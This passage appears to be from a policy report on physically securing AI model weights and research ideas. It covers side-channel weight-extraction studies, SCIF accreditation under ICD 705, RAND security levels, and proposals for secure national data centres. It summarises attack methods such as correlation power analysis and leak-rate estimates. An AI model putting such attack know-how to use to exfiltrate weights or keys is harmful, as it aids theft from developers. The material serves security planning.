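A simple calculation shows why stray signals are a much greater danger to some secrets than to others. Suppose an attacker outside the building can read 1,000 bits per second from a stray signal, without errors. The rate is an assumption for illustration. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so:

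8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8,000,000,000 seconds, or about 254 years

A 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second:

256 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 0.256 seconds

The attacker would need an uninterrupted signal about 254 times faster to get the whole model in one year. By then the developer would probably have released a better model.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kraken* that a thief doesn't always need to steal a whole model. Companies often adapt an openly available model by training only a small set of additional weights, and only these are secret, since the thief can download the original. If these were 100 million one-byte parameters, the same signal would carry them out in a little over nine days. This doesn't help against a frontier model whose original weights are also secret, unless the thief has already stolen an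 earlier version.

The encryption key is the more worrying target. A leaked key is useful only to someone who also has an encrypted copy of the model, but a thief might get that copy by pulling a drive from a rack or recording traffic on a line. The key would then make the copy readable. A company with a limited budget for shielding should therefore start with the equipment that stores and uses its keys, rather than the whole data hall.

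### What researchers have recovered from running models

The calculation assumes that the attacker can turn a stray signal into readable data. Researchers have tested how far this is possible for neural networks by using side channels, which are physical by-products of computing such as power use or electromagnetic radiation.

The usual method is statistical. The attacker knows the model's inputs, guesses the value of one weight and predicts how the chip's power use should rise and fall if the guess is right. The attacker compares that prediction with many recordings of the chip's actual power use, keeps the guess that fits best and moves on to the next weight.

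Horvath and colleagues used this method on a small two-layer image-recognition network running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. The Nano's chip has no metal cover. With a probe right next to the chip, they extracted weights from the specialised units that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI chips. They describe this as the first such result. They also ran a language model on a desktop graphics card and picked up its signals from 100 centimetres away, through glass. This exploratory experiment shows that information about the model leaks at that distance, but this falls far short of recovering the model.

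*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the method could ever recover a complete network. Horvath worked on both studies. The researchers simulated an attacker instead of measuring a real chip, and gave the attacker noise-free recordings, which are better than any real attacker could expect. They then counted how many recordings the attacker would need to make a copy that performs as well as the original.

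| Study | Model | Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Two-layer image network on a small device | Probe next to the exposed chip, known inputs | Extracted weights |
| Horvath and colleagues | Language model on a desktop graphics card | 100 cm away, through glass | Exploratory evidence of leakage |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Eight-layer image network | Simulated, no noise | Working copy from 5,000 recordings |
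| Qaiss and colleagues | VGG-11, an 11-layer image network | Simulated, no noise | Working copy from 20,000 recordings |
| Qaiss and colleagues | ResNet-18, a 21-layer image network | Simulated, no noise | 200,000 recordings were not enough |
| Qaiss and colleagues | First layer of a network only | Simulated, realistic noise | Needs more than 10 million recordings |

The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights made little difference. One reason is that a network discards detail from layer to layer, so the data in deeper layers varies less. The attacker needs that variation to tell a right guess from a wrong one. Rounding also makes guessing harder, because several candidate weights can produce exactly the same result.

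Under the same ideal conditions, the attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method. Recovering the exact weights of even a simple network could take more than 150,000 recordings. This is further evidence that an attacker with good measuring equipment would do better to target the key than the weights.

A thief doesn't need every weight to be exact, and Qaiss and colleagues found that a working copy takes far fewer recordings than a perfect one. But a small amount of noise could raise the number of recordings needed a hundredfold, and their attack failed with realistic noise. Exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions remains an open problem.

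Experiments on other hardware have had similar limits. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reviews attacks on microcontrollers and specialised AI chips. In one attack on a chip that does many calculations at once, researchers recovered weights only from the first two layers and only for the simplest type of filter.

A data centre should be an even harder target, since a frontier model runs across many chips at once and their signals overlap. This is an extrapolation, because the complete networks in these tests were image models with at most 21 layers. RAND's OC5 attackers may also know unpublished methods.

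On the published evidence, however, an attacker would have to put equipment very close to the chips to steal weights through leaked signals. Anyone who can get that close may also be able to take a drive. To protect weights, it therefore seems better to spend money on a fence that keeps people a hundred metres away, and on checking what enters the server racks, than on foil in the walls.

### Research ideas are small enough to overhear

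An AI company's research ideas are a separate issue from its weights, and the follow-up report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers them. It uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including new model designs and ways to clean training data, improve a model after its main training, or run it faster.

Such ideas are valuable because a thief who also has the chips, data and engineers can use a new training method on every later model, while stolen weights provide only one model. The report cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

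Some of these ideas are also small enough to explain in a few sentences of conversation, and the report found no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal. Participants in its workshop said that an overheard phone call could have leaked even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A 3,000-character page describing such an idea would leak in 24 seconds at 1,000 bits per second.

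Sound and screens matter much more for protecting insights than for protecting weights, because a single overheard meeting may be enough to steal an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider watching and listening to be only one step in a much more complicated operation to steal weights. They list 44 ways to steal insights, including six they added specifically for this purpose. Three of the six are surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside and looking over somebody's shoulder.

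The report sets out five insight security levels that match RAND's five classes of attacker. At level 3, companies prevent people from looking in through windows, require clear desks in sensitive areas and ban external removable media. Level 4 adds SCIF-like measures: radio-frequency shielding, acoustically isolated rooms, masking noise on windows, privacy filters on screens, and bans on outside devices and wireless internet. Level 5 requires isolated, hardened facilities with shielding against emanations. ICD 705 could supply the construction details for much of this, although its acoustic rules would need strengthening against deliberate interception.

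The twenty specialists at the report's May 2025 workshop disagreed about whether these measures are worthwhile. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or cost-effective, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. This may partly reflect experience, since intelligence officers are more likely to have seen the attacks these measures guard against, but are also used to working in buildings that have them.

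The participants agreed much more about the danger from people, and ranked human intelligence, such as bribery, planted job candidates and careful questioning, as the most serious threat. Employees can also give away secrets by accident, at a conference or over dinner. A soundproof room protects only the conversations inside it, and AI researchers also work at home, in shared offices and while travelling.

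A company does not have to protect its insights and weights equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that chooses level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights, because it believes attackers are more likely to target the weights. Such a company would have little reason to soundproof its research offices and could spend the money on guards and access control at the data hall instead.

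## Who decides how strong a SCIF must be, and could an AI company get one accredited?

For each SCIF, an accrediting official decides which walls, alarms and shielding the site needs, which substitutes are good enough and whether the finished facility passes. An AI company needs a government sponsor to get a SCIF accredited, and holding commercial weights doesn't give an agency a reason to sponsor it. A company that wants SCIF-grade protection will therefore usually have to decide for itself which attacker to plan for and who inspects the result.

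### The attacker behind the rules

ICD 705 has no equivalent of RAND's attacker classes, with their team sizes and budgets. Instead, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec tells the accrediting official and the site security manager, who oversees security during construction, to evaluate each proposed SCIF separately. Their evaluation may include four analyses:

- Threat: what an adversary is able to do, what it intends and what opportunities it has.
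- Vulnerability: how exposed a building, procedure, policy or piece of equipment is to attack.
- Probability: how likely an attack or other harmful event is.
- Consequence: how much an attack would cost in money, resources or damage to the mission.

The Tech Spec gives no formula for combining these, so the result depends on the official's judgment. The official may decide that the site can meet a standard in an unusual way, or that it needs extra protection.

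How strong a SCIF must be depends heavily on its location. For SCIFs at American diplomatic sites, officials use the Security Environment Threat List to determine the technical threat at each location. TEMPEST specialists also use a list from the National Security Agency. Both lists are classified, and so, normally, is any document that links a threat level to a particular SCIF's location. The Tech Spec warns that a SCIF may need more protection if a country with a high or critical threat rating has a diplomatic presence nearby. A company can't look up the government's threat ratings, even if it knows who its neighbours are.

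The Tech Spec includes measures against eavesdropping and secret entry, as well as rules for watching construction workers. These suggest that the expected attacker is a foreign intelligence service working at close range, which might rent the office next door, place someone on the building crew, or enter at night and leave no trace.

An intelligence service usually wants to stay unnoticed, because stolen intelligence loses value once its owner knows about the theft. Someone who steals weights has less reason to hide, because the copy still works after the company discovers the theft. A company that borrows the SCIF rules should therefore worry more about a fast, noisy break-in than the rules' writers may have.

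### Designing against a fixed attacker

The alternative is to describe one attacker, which security engineers call a design basis threat, and design the building to defeat it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* does part of this by adopting RAND's OC5 attacker. But RAND defines that attacker by the staff and budget of a whole operation, while a building designer needs to know how many people might come through the wall and what tools they would carry. The Standard also takes its alarm deadlines of five and fifteen minutes from ICD 705 rather than deriving them from the OC5 attacker.

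A company could supply the missing details itself. Suppose it plans for four intruders with battery-powered saws and a van, helped by an employee who has told them which rack to look for. Testers could build a section of the proposed wall and attack it with the same saws. If the wall lasts 90 seconds and the plan assumed five minutes, the company has to strengthen the wall or detect the intruders earlier. The exercise also shows whether two guards who arrive on time could stop the four intruders.

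A company can use this method without government help because it doesn't depend on classified lists. It also lets outsiders compare companies that plan for the same attacker. Its weakness is that the company chooses which attacker to plan for, and may choose one that its building can already stop.

ICD 705 provides detailed designs and allows them to be adjusted to the site, which can save money in a remote location. But it relies on an official who can see the threat information and is responsible for accepting the risk. The consequence analysis is especially hard to hand over to a company because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on outsiders, and the company has more reason to count its own losses than theirs.

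A company could combine the two methods by first defining the attacker it wants to stop, then taking designs from ICD 705 and testing whether they would work against that attacker.

### From sponsor to accreditation

Under ODNI's directive, the authority to accredit SCIFs belongs to the heads of intelligence agencies. Each head may delegate it to a single named accrediting official. That official may let others decide on particular SCIFs but remains responsible for their decisions. The main stages are:

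| Stage | Who is responsible | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | A government agency | The agency establishes that the site needs to handle SCI |
| Concept approval | Accrediting official | The official reviews the basic design before construction |
| Construction security plan | Site security manager | The manager writes the plan, and the official approves it before anyone awards the building contract |
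| TEMPEST review | Certified TEMPEST technical authority | The authority checks the plans for stray-signal risks and recommends countermeasures |
| Construction | Site security manager, with surveillance technicians if required | They control the site, inspect the work and watch the workers |
| Inspection | Accrediting official or a representative | The inspector checks the facility and its documents |
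| Accreditation | Accrediting official | The official issues the letter and reports the SCIF to a central register |

The construction security plan exists because a worker could hide a microphone or weaken a wall before the SCIF opens. According to the Tech Spec, the plan may include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. The builders should be American companies using American citizens, though permanent residents and some other protected groups may also work on the project. The accrediting official must ensure there are extra safeguards for non-citizens. The site security manager must report any security violation to the official within three business days.

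Surveillance of uncleared workers starts earlier where the threat is greater. In countries with a low or medium technical threat, it begins with work on the SCIF itself or the installation of major utilities, whichever comes first. In countries with a high or critical threat, it also covers earlier work on public or administrative areas next door.

The hardest part of ICD 705 for a company to add to an existing data hall would be the monitoring of construction workers, because the hall has already been built. The company could still strengthen the walls and search them for hidden devices.

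The fixed facility checklist is the main record of the finished SCIF. It covers details as small as how the builders fastened steel mesh to the studs. It must also identify outside connections to systems such as power and environmental controls, and the measures that protect them. That would be useful in a data hall, where an outside supplier might adjust the cooling remotely.

ODNI's 2016 version of ICS 705-2 requires inspectors to review this checklist along with the construction security plan, operating procedures, emergency plans and any waivers. The accrediting official may also order a search for hidden listening devices. Under the Tech Spec, only teams that the government has established or sponsored may carry out such searches in a SCIF.

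### How a SCIF keeps or loses accreditation

The SCIF's security officer inspects it every year and sends the results to the accrediting official. Government inspectors must return at least every five years and can come at short notice and outside working hours. The Tech Spec requires that inspectors with the right clearances be admitted without delay.

Under ODNI's standard, a SCIF needs re-accreditation under the current rules after a major modification, or when the threat or the sensitivity of its work changes. The standard doesn't define "major". A company that replaces the racks, power supply and cooling for each new generation of chips might have to seek re-accreditation repeatedly.

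Some accreditations also expire. Adamo Security reports that, under the 2022 revision of ICS 705-2, the expiry date depends on when the government expects the contract to end, and a company that needs more time must apply at least 30 days before that date. A Marine Corps (2024) message cites the revision, which confirms that it exists but doesn't confirm Adamo's account of its contents.

An accrediting official who finds security unsatisfactory may suspend or revoke the accreditation. The SCIF then closes until its staff correct the problem, and all SCI has to move to another SCIF. Documents are fairly simple to move, but an AI company would need a second accredited data hall with enough chips to run the model, or the closure could take its product offline. That risk would give the company a strong reason to follow the rules, but it could also make officials reluctant to enforce them.

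### Mitigations, waivers and sharing

Buildings rarely match a specification exactly. ICD 705 handles deviations in two ways, depending on whether the protection is still as good as the standard requires.

A mitigation is a different way of reaching the same level of protection. Suppose a cooling duct in a data hall can't be fitted with the usual steel bars, but a welded grille of another design would resist cutting just as well. The accrediting official may approve the grille after documenting that it protects at least as well as the standard requires, and the SCIF then still meets the standard.

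A waiver allows a SCIF to depart from the standard itself. Under ODNI's directive, the accrediting official must request a waiver in writing and explain the mission need and the exact departure. Only the head of the agency or one named senior official, who can't be the accrediting official, can approve it. The agency reports every approved waiver to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center within 30 days, and the accreditation letter states when the SCIF should meet the standard.

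Going beyond the standard also requires a waiver. This fits the aim of reciprocal use, since agencies with stricter rules of their own might refuse to use each other's SCIFs. A company without accreditation can build thicker walls or keep guards closer without a waiver, and it may need to if it is planning for an OC5 attacker.

A SCIF accredited without waivers must be available to other intelligence agencies unless an agency head makes an exception. Before another agency uses the SCIF, both agencies' accrediting officials sign a co-use agreement. In a contractor's SCIF, ODNI requires a separate agreement for each contract or proposal. Sharing saves money on spaces such as conference rooms, but in a data hall it would let more people near the weights, so an AI company that sought accreditation would probably want an exception.

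### Why commercial weights don't qualify

A company that wants to handle SCI at its own site needs approval for itself as well as for the room. The company's approval is called a facility clearance or, in the current regulation, an entity eligibility determination. It covers the company's ownership, managers and reason for seeing classified information.

The regulation, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, bars a company from applying for its own clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it. The company must also:

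- need classified information for a legitimate government requirement
- be organised under American law and located in the United States or its territories
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct
- have cleared people as its senior manager, security officer and head of insider-threat security
- be free of foreign ownership or influence that the government considers too great a risk

A company with a clearance still needs separate approval of its safeguards before it can store classified material. The government may end the clearance when the company no longer needs classified information. The company also may not use its clearance in advertising, including to promote its commercial model.

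The sponsor has to show a specific need. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (2019) told companies in a briefing that it would reject a request made before a contract award unless the bidder needed classified information during the bidding. After the award, the company must need the information to carry out the contract, so wanting to protect its own secrets would not be enough at either stage.

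The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5105.21-V3* (2012) adds conditions for a SCIF at a contractor's site. The sponsoring agency must have a valid contractual requirement for SCI. The request for concept approval must include DD Form 254, which sets out the contract's security requirements and must list the same location as the fixed facility checklist. Officials may approve the concept while the company's Top Secret facility clearance is pending, but the SCIF can't receive final accreditation until the company has the clearance.

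### Four possible routes

An AI company could try to get around these obstacles in four ways:

| Route | Who would approve the building | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A classified contract involving SCI | An intelligence agency's accrediting official | Accreditation depends on the contract's needs |
| Government classification of the weights | An accrediting official, if the weights became SCI | Commercial weights normally fall outside the classification rules |
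| A new law | Whichever body the law named | Congress would have to create the system |
| Private self-certification | The company's own security staff | Nobody outside the company has to check the result |

A classified contract is the most established route to accreditation for an AI company. An agency might hire the company to run its model on intelligence data, and the copy of the weights used for that work could then be kept in an accredited SCIF. The SCIF would not protect the company's other copies.

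The company might try to put its commercial weights in the same SCIF. The Tech Spec has rules for unclassified computers inside SCIFs, so a SCIF can hold unclassified systems too. But the agency would have little reason to accredit a huge commercial data hall for a small contract. If the accreditation expired with the contract, government oversight of the commercial weights would also end.

The government could instead try to classify the weights. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers would normally fall outside the order, though a model trained for an agency could qualify. Even Top Secret weights would be SCI only if the government also placed them in an intelligence compartment. Otherwise, they would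 fall under the general federal rules for storing Top Secret material, which don't require a SCIF.

A new law could create a separate accreditation for buildings that hold valuable weights, whether or not the weights were classified. It would have to specify which models it covered, who would inspect the buildings and what would happen if a building failed. It could also let the inspectors use classified threat information on a company's behalf. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority as ways to improve employee vetting, but it doesn't propose a law to accredit buildings.

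### Can a company certify itself?

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes the fourth route. It replaces "classified information" in the ICD 705 rules with "SL5-protected information" and lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility. An appendix lists as an open question whether such accreditation "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation".

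The practical case for self-certification is that a company without a sponsor can start immediately. The task force behind the Standard wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and waiting for a classified contract or a new law could make that impossible. The company's own staff may also understand a data hall better than an inspector who is used to offices, and they have an interest in good security because a theft could destroy much of the company's competitive advantage.

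The main argument against letting a company's chief security officer accredit its own facility is that the officer isn't independent. The officer works for managers who may want the building open before the next training run, and would have to delay the project if an inspection found a serious fault. A government accrediting official doesn't depend on the company for a salary or promotion.

Letting the site security manager accredit the facility makes this problem worse. Under ICD 705, that manager runs security during construction and reports faults to the accrediting official, while a third person decides on waivers. The SL5 Standard would let the manager approve work he or she supervised. Unless the company assigned waivers to someone else, the manager could also waive the faults.

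Government accreditation shows that a facility meets ICD 705 or has approved exceptions, but it doesn't prove that the building would stop an OC5 attacker. A company that tested its building against realistic break-in attempts every year might learn more than one that received a government inspection every five years. Even so, self-certification by the site security manager gives outsiders very little reason to trust the result.

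A company could restore some of the missing checks without a government sponsor. It could have its site security manager inspect the work, its chief security officer approve the building, and reserve waivers for a committee of the board. It could also hire an outside assessor who may enter without notice and report directly to the board. The government's system already uses some private certification. The Tech Spec's list of documents that a SCIF's security officer keeps includes, where applicable, a certificate under UL 2050, a private testing organisation's standard for alarm systems.

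The assessor would need the power to stop the company from loading weights into a building that failed the assessment. Even then, the company would be paying the assessor and could hire a more lenient one next time, whereas it can't replace a government official who closes its SCIF.

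## Who has proposed SCIF-grade protection for weights, and what do they ask for?

In early 2024, proposals to protect AI models with SCIFs concerned a secure room for outside auditors. By 2025, they included government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. RAND pointed its readers to the ICD 705 Tech Spec. Other writers mostly use "SCIF", or RAND's SL5, as shorthand for the strongest protection available, without saying how much of ICD 705 a company would have to follow.

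### A secure room for auditors

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, made an early proposal on the online forum LessWrong. Their undated post discusses the January 2024 Mistral leak and recommends RAND's 2023 interim report, so it probably came out before RAND's final report.

The proposal is meant to resolve a conflict between preventing leaks and giving auditors enough access. According to the proposal, Mistral had shared its full model with a few other companies, and an employee at one of them leaked it. A developer could prevent such leaks by only letting outsiders send the model questions over the internet. But auditors who see only the answers can easily miss hidden faults and can hardly study the model's inner workings.

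Volkov and colleagues would give auditors the full weights inside a SCIF. The auditors would hand over their phones and belongings at the door, work however they liked, and leave without any papers or drives. The proposal for everyday research on frontier models is milder: researchers would use a laptop that has no USB port or printer connection and does little except connect to the company's research system. A dishonest researcher could still copy what is on the screen, but only as fast as a person can read and write.

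They say SCIFs give a lot of security for a little investment, but they left the cost analysis for later and did not estimate how much SCIFs would slow auditors down. To save money, they suggest using existing SCIFs, such as those at universities. That may be difficult, because the agency responsible for an accredited SCIF would probably have to agree.

The proposals also describe a SCIF that is stronger than the rules require, with armed guards and protection against electromagnetic leaks. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in their AI Frontiers article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, describe thick concrete walls and armed guards, and still expect a national AI project to need more security than most SCIFs have. Yet a SCIF in the United States can have plasterboard walls, no shielding and guards who are 15 minutes away. A company that ordered "a SCIF" without further requirements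 could get a much weaker building than the proposals describe.

### RAND's physical measures

RAND's 2024 report set out more precise requirements. The physical measures become stricter with each security level, and each level includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Main physical measures for the weights |
|---|---|
| SL2 | Guards admit only authorised people, and staff log visitors. An ordinary commercial cloud data centre is enough. |
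| SL3 | Guards or locks protect the data centre at all times. Staff search it frequently for intruders and routinely for unauthorised devices. |
| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems cover every way in, so that no one or two people can enter without further approval. Phones, laptops and memory sticks stay out. The weights are in a separate room, away from windows and thin shared walls. |
| SL5 | Several armed guards are present at all times, and nobody works on the system alone. Staff inspect every device often, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. |

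RAND calls for SCIF rules only at its top security level, SL5. At SL4, it asks for protection against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, and explicitly does not require a SCIF-like solution. SL4 still rules out many existing arrangements, such as a cloud provider keeping a company's servers in a shared room.

At SL5, RAND calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret SCI on every system that holds the weights or can reach them. It refers companies to the Tech Spec for some of the details and to government bodies for the rest. It adds that government accreditation, in which an official confirms that a facility meets ICD 705, "is not necessary".

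The isolated room is also only part of RAND's plan for SL5. Training, and research that needs direct access to the weights, would take place on a network with no connection to the outside. Several people would have to approve anything that left it, and no more than 50 gigabytes a month could leave by all routes combined. At that rate, the one-terabyte model used as an example earlier would take 20 months to get out:

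1,000 gigabytes ÷ 50 gigabytes per month = 20 months

A commercial model also has to serve customers, which it can't do from a sealed network. RAND recommends developing a new kind of hardware security module for this. Existing modules are tamper-resistant devices that store and use secret keys without revealing them. The new version would store a whole model, answer requests and allow limited further training, but have no way to output the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches, because not even a group of colluding insiders could read the weights.

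RAND knew of no such device in 2024. If somebody builds one, the building's physical security will matter less, because a thief who reached the rack would find only a sealed box. Until then, a company that wants SL5 for a model it sells has to rely more on the building's security.

### From weights to researchers

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the idea from weights to people, calling for AI researchers to work in SCIFs.

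In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies should not wait for dangerous models before securing their data halls. He answered the objection that stealing the weights of a model like GPT-4 does little harm and that dangerous models are still years away. The laboratories, he replied, were already developing the algorithmic secrets behind those later models. A company that waited until it had dangerous weights to build a secure data hall could by then have lost the methods for making them.

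Aschenbrenner also wrote that the labs could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who use other people's hacking tools. That was probably an exaggeration, because a year later Thiergart put most frontier labs between SL2 and SL3, which would stop amateurs. Some labs may have improved during that year, though.

He did not expect companies to solve the problem alone. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. "Somewhere in a SCIF, the endgame will be on," he wrote. An agency would then be directly involved, and at least some of the information might be classified. That could remove the main obstacle to accreditation, which is that commercial weights are not SCI.

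### New sites for a national project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a government project on superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than people at all tasks, would need. Harris and Harris, from the firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data centre with former special forces operators. They believe superintelligence would almost certainly need SL5.

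They want new facilities for both the machines and the researchers, at undeveloped sites far from cities. The distance makes it harder for a spy to hide listening equipment among ordinary offices, and it reduces the harm to neighbours if someone attacks the site. Inside the data centre, the servers would stand well away from the inner and outer walls to weaken any stray signals, which would make the campus larger. They also report that several teams looking into upgrading existing data centres had provisionally concluded that it couldn't be done.

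The report's most useful addition concerns sabotage. One former operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the data centre's infrastructure, and the head of security there thought repairs would take at least six months. The report does not name the part, but says cheap additions could block the simplest versions of the attack.

Sabotage can also lead to theft. If an attacker disables the only secure data centre during a race with another country, the developer must either stop work or move its model to a less secure site, where the attacker may find it easier to steal. ICD 705 does little to prevent such sabotage because its rules are designed to protect secrets. A data hall could meet every requirement for walls and alarms and still depend on exposed power or cooling equipment outside.

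The report is less convincing on stray signals. Harris and Harris consider it plausible that some states can already steal weights directly through TEMPEST and similar attacks, but they redacted the passage that might support this. The evidence they share is a demonstration in which attackers worked out a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use. Recovering a model's architecture is much easier than recovering its weights, and the published experiments discussed earlier fall well short of stealing a large model. Readers can't check the claim, and much of the rest of the report also depends on anonymous interviews.

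### A sprint to SL5

Later in 2025, Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, wrote a plan for the government called *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. It proposes a two-to-three-year national programme covering hardware, software, staff, facilities and shared security services. He judged that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation.

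The part on facilities has three steps:

1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would study the feasibility of an SL5 data centre with the Defense and Energy departments. They would check whether existing government and commercial sites could be upgraded, and write detailed construction requirements.
2. The Defense or Energy department would build small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones.
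3. Government and industry would then build full-scale SL5 data centres. The government would own them, and partnerships similar to those behind the Energy Department's national laboratories would operate them.

Nevo does not mention SCIFs or ICD 705. His first step would produce new requirements, which could draw partly on existing SCIF rules.

The pilot sites would also be used in an emergency to secure a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. This is a sensible use for a small building, but the developer would already have trained the model somewhere less secure, and any checkpoints or backups left there would still be exposed. An attacker might already have a copy. Moving the model would work best if the developer had limited and tracked its copies from the start, as RAND recommends beginning at SL2.

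Nevo proposes that government teams test the defences of important AI systems every three months. The National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the Central Intelligence Agency would lead the tests, which would include physical break-ins, hacking and the use of employees' passwords. Owners would have to fix critical faults quickly.

### Who would decide, pay and enforce

The proposals differ most in what they expect from the government:

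| Proposal | When protection would apply | Who would pay | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkov and colleagues | During audits and frontier research, with no capability threshold | Not stated | Not stated |
| RAND | When a company decides it must stop the strongest attackers | The company | The company |
| Harris and Harris | Before anyone builds superintelligence | The government for security, investors for AI development | The government, probably led by the Energy Department |
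| Nevo | If AI becomes strategically important enough | The government for pilots, government and industry for full-scale sites | Undecided: adoption could be compulsory, rewarded or voluntary |

None of these proposals gives companies a test for deciding when a model needs SCIF-grade protection. RAND deliberately leaves this open. It says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they show what different measures are likely to achieve, not which level a particular model needs.

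RAND expected companies to make that decision in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that match precautions to a model's dangerous abilities. In 2024, it found that these frameworks did not yet include concrete security plans.

Nevo's reading of two frameworks in 2025 suggests the commitments were still weak. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these documents, so either policy may have changed since.

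DeepMind's commitment to SL2 requires especially little physical security. Under RAND's definitions, a company meets SL2's requirements for guarding a data centre by using a standard cloud provider, so it could keep the commitment without improving its buildings. RAND asks for SCIF-grade protection only at SL5, three levels higher, and nothing in the commitment as Nevo describes it would lead a company to that level.

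### The government's position

The US government has shown interest in secure AI data centres, mainly for its own use. In a section on military and intelligence needs, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The plan's entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, *2025 AI Action Plan*, classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than to private companies.

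An agency could still write such a standard into a contract for running models on classified data, and the developer might then find it cheaper to build all its new data halls the same way. But the plan itself doesn't require a company to protect its commercial weights in a particular kind of building.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further by formally recommending a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, as Harris and Harris note. A project on that model would give the government a direct role in choosing and guarding the sites.

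In their April 2025 report, Harris and Harris found no consistent framework for data centre security in general. Operators mostly followed the requirements in their customers' contracts, so protection varied with how much risk each customer would accept. Harris and Harris thought the president or Congress would have to set stricter and more consistent rules.

### Would anyone adopt it?

Many people doubt that a commercial laboratory would accept this much isolation. A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris one reason. He guessed that the company's leaders understood the threat from foreign spies but expected no serious punishment for weak security, whereas they would lose power and glory if they fell behind in the race to AGI. He had no direct knowledge of their thinking, but the incentive he described doesn't depend on their motives.

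Nevo accepts much of this, noting that a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, and that it would suffer only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state stole or tampered with its model. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the research needed for SL5 would take up to five years and adds that the expense gives companies the wrong incentives.

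SL5 also requires sacrifices that customers would notice. Under RAND's benchmark, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a service that has gone down. Customers and some engineers would find that hard to accept during a long outage.

Nevo replies that the government should create an option by developing the tools and testing the buildings now, without forcing anyone to use them. That way, preparation alone doesn't slow AI development, and if a model later becomes critical to national security, the country will be able to protect it quickly. Harris and Harris also want the government to pay for security and help develop tools that make secure research less awkward.

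These replies address the cost of preparing a secure data centre better than they address the decision to move a model into it. The data centre protects nothing until that happens, and a company in a close race would have the same reasons to avoid the move as before. Somebody would still have to decide that a model had become dangerous enough to move, and have the authority to make the company move it.

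Experience in defence may make adoption more likely than it seems from Silicon Valley. A reviewer of the LessWrong proposal reported, from personal conversations, that Defense Department policy staff assume AI development will use SCIFs at some point. The reviewer wasn't sure whether that assumption reflected hard-earned experience or just habit.

### Would it give too much power to the state or the largest companies?

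Political objections apply mainly to the larger plans, because a government-owned site holding the most capable models could greatly change who controls AI, which a secure room for auditors would barely affect. The Effective Altruism Forum summary supports a partnership between government and industry but warns that government involvement "carries its own risks".

Harris and Harris warn that if a national project succeeded in both protecting and controlling a superintelligence, a handful of people would control the most powerful technology ever created. Tight security makes this danger worse because it requires that few people know the project's plans.

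They propose several safeguards, partly modelled on the control of nuclear weapons:

- Several leaders with different responsibilities would have to approve major decisions.
- Overseers would speak directly to technical staff instead of relying on managers.
- Researchers who reported problems would have legal protection.
- The project would be answerable to elected officials.
- Useful technology would eventually pass to the open market.

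They also argue that Chinese control of superintelligence would be worse, since an American project could at least include public oversight. That argument is relevant to someone who believes the choice is between two national projects, but less persuasive to someone who would prefer several private companies to compete, with no single organisation in charge. The authors admit that checks take time and that secrecy limits who can take part in them. Safeguards that slow decisions down are also the most likely to give way in an emergency.

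A related worry is that expensive security favours large companies. A start-up can't build an SL5 data centre, so a rule requiring one could keep it out of the market. Harris and Harris acknowledge that if the leading laboratories merged and shared the project's revenue according to their market value, there would be a real risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. They concede most of the objection by responding that only the largest laboratories may be able to take part by then anyway.

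Sharing secure buildings is a better answer. Nevo proposes that the government own the secure data centres. A smaller developer could then in principle rent space in one, though he doesn't say on what terms. Volkov and colleagues similarly argue that a secure room with enough computing power could let university researchers study models that companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

### Should ordinary security come first?

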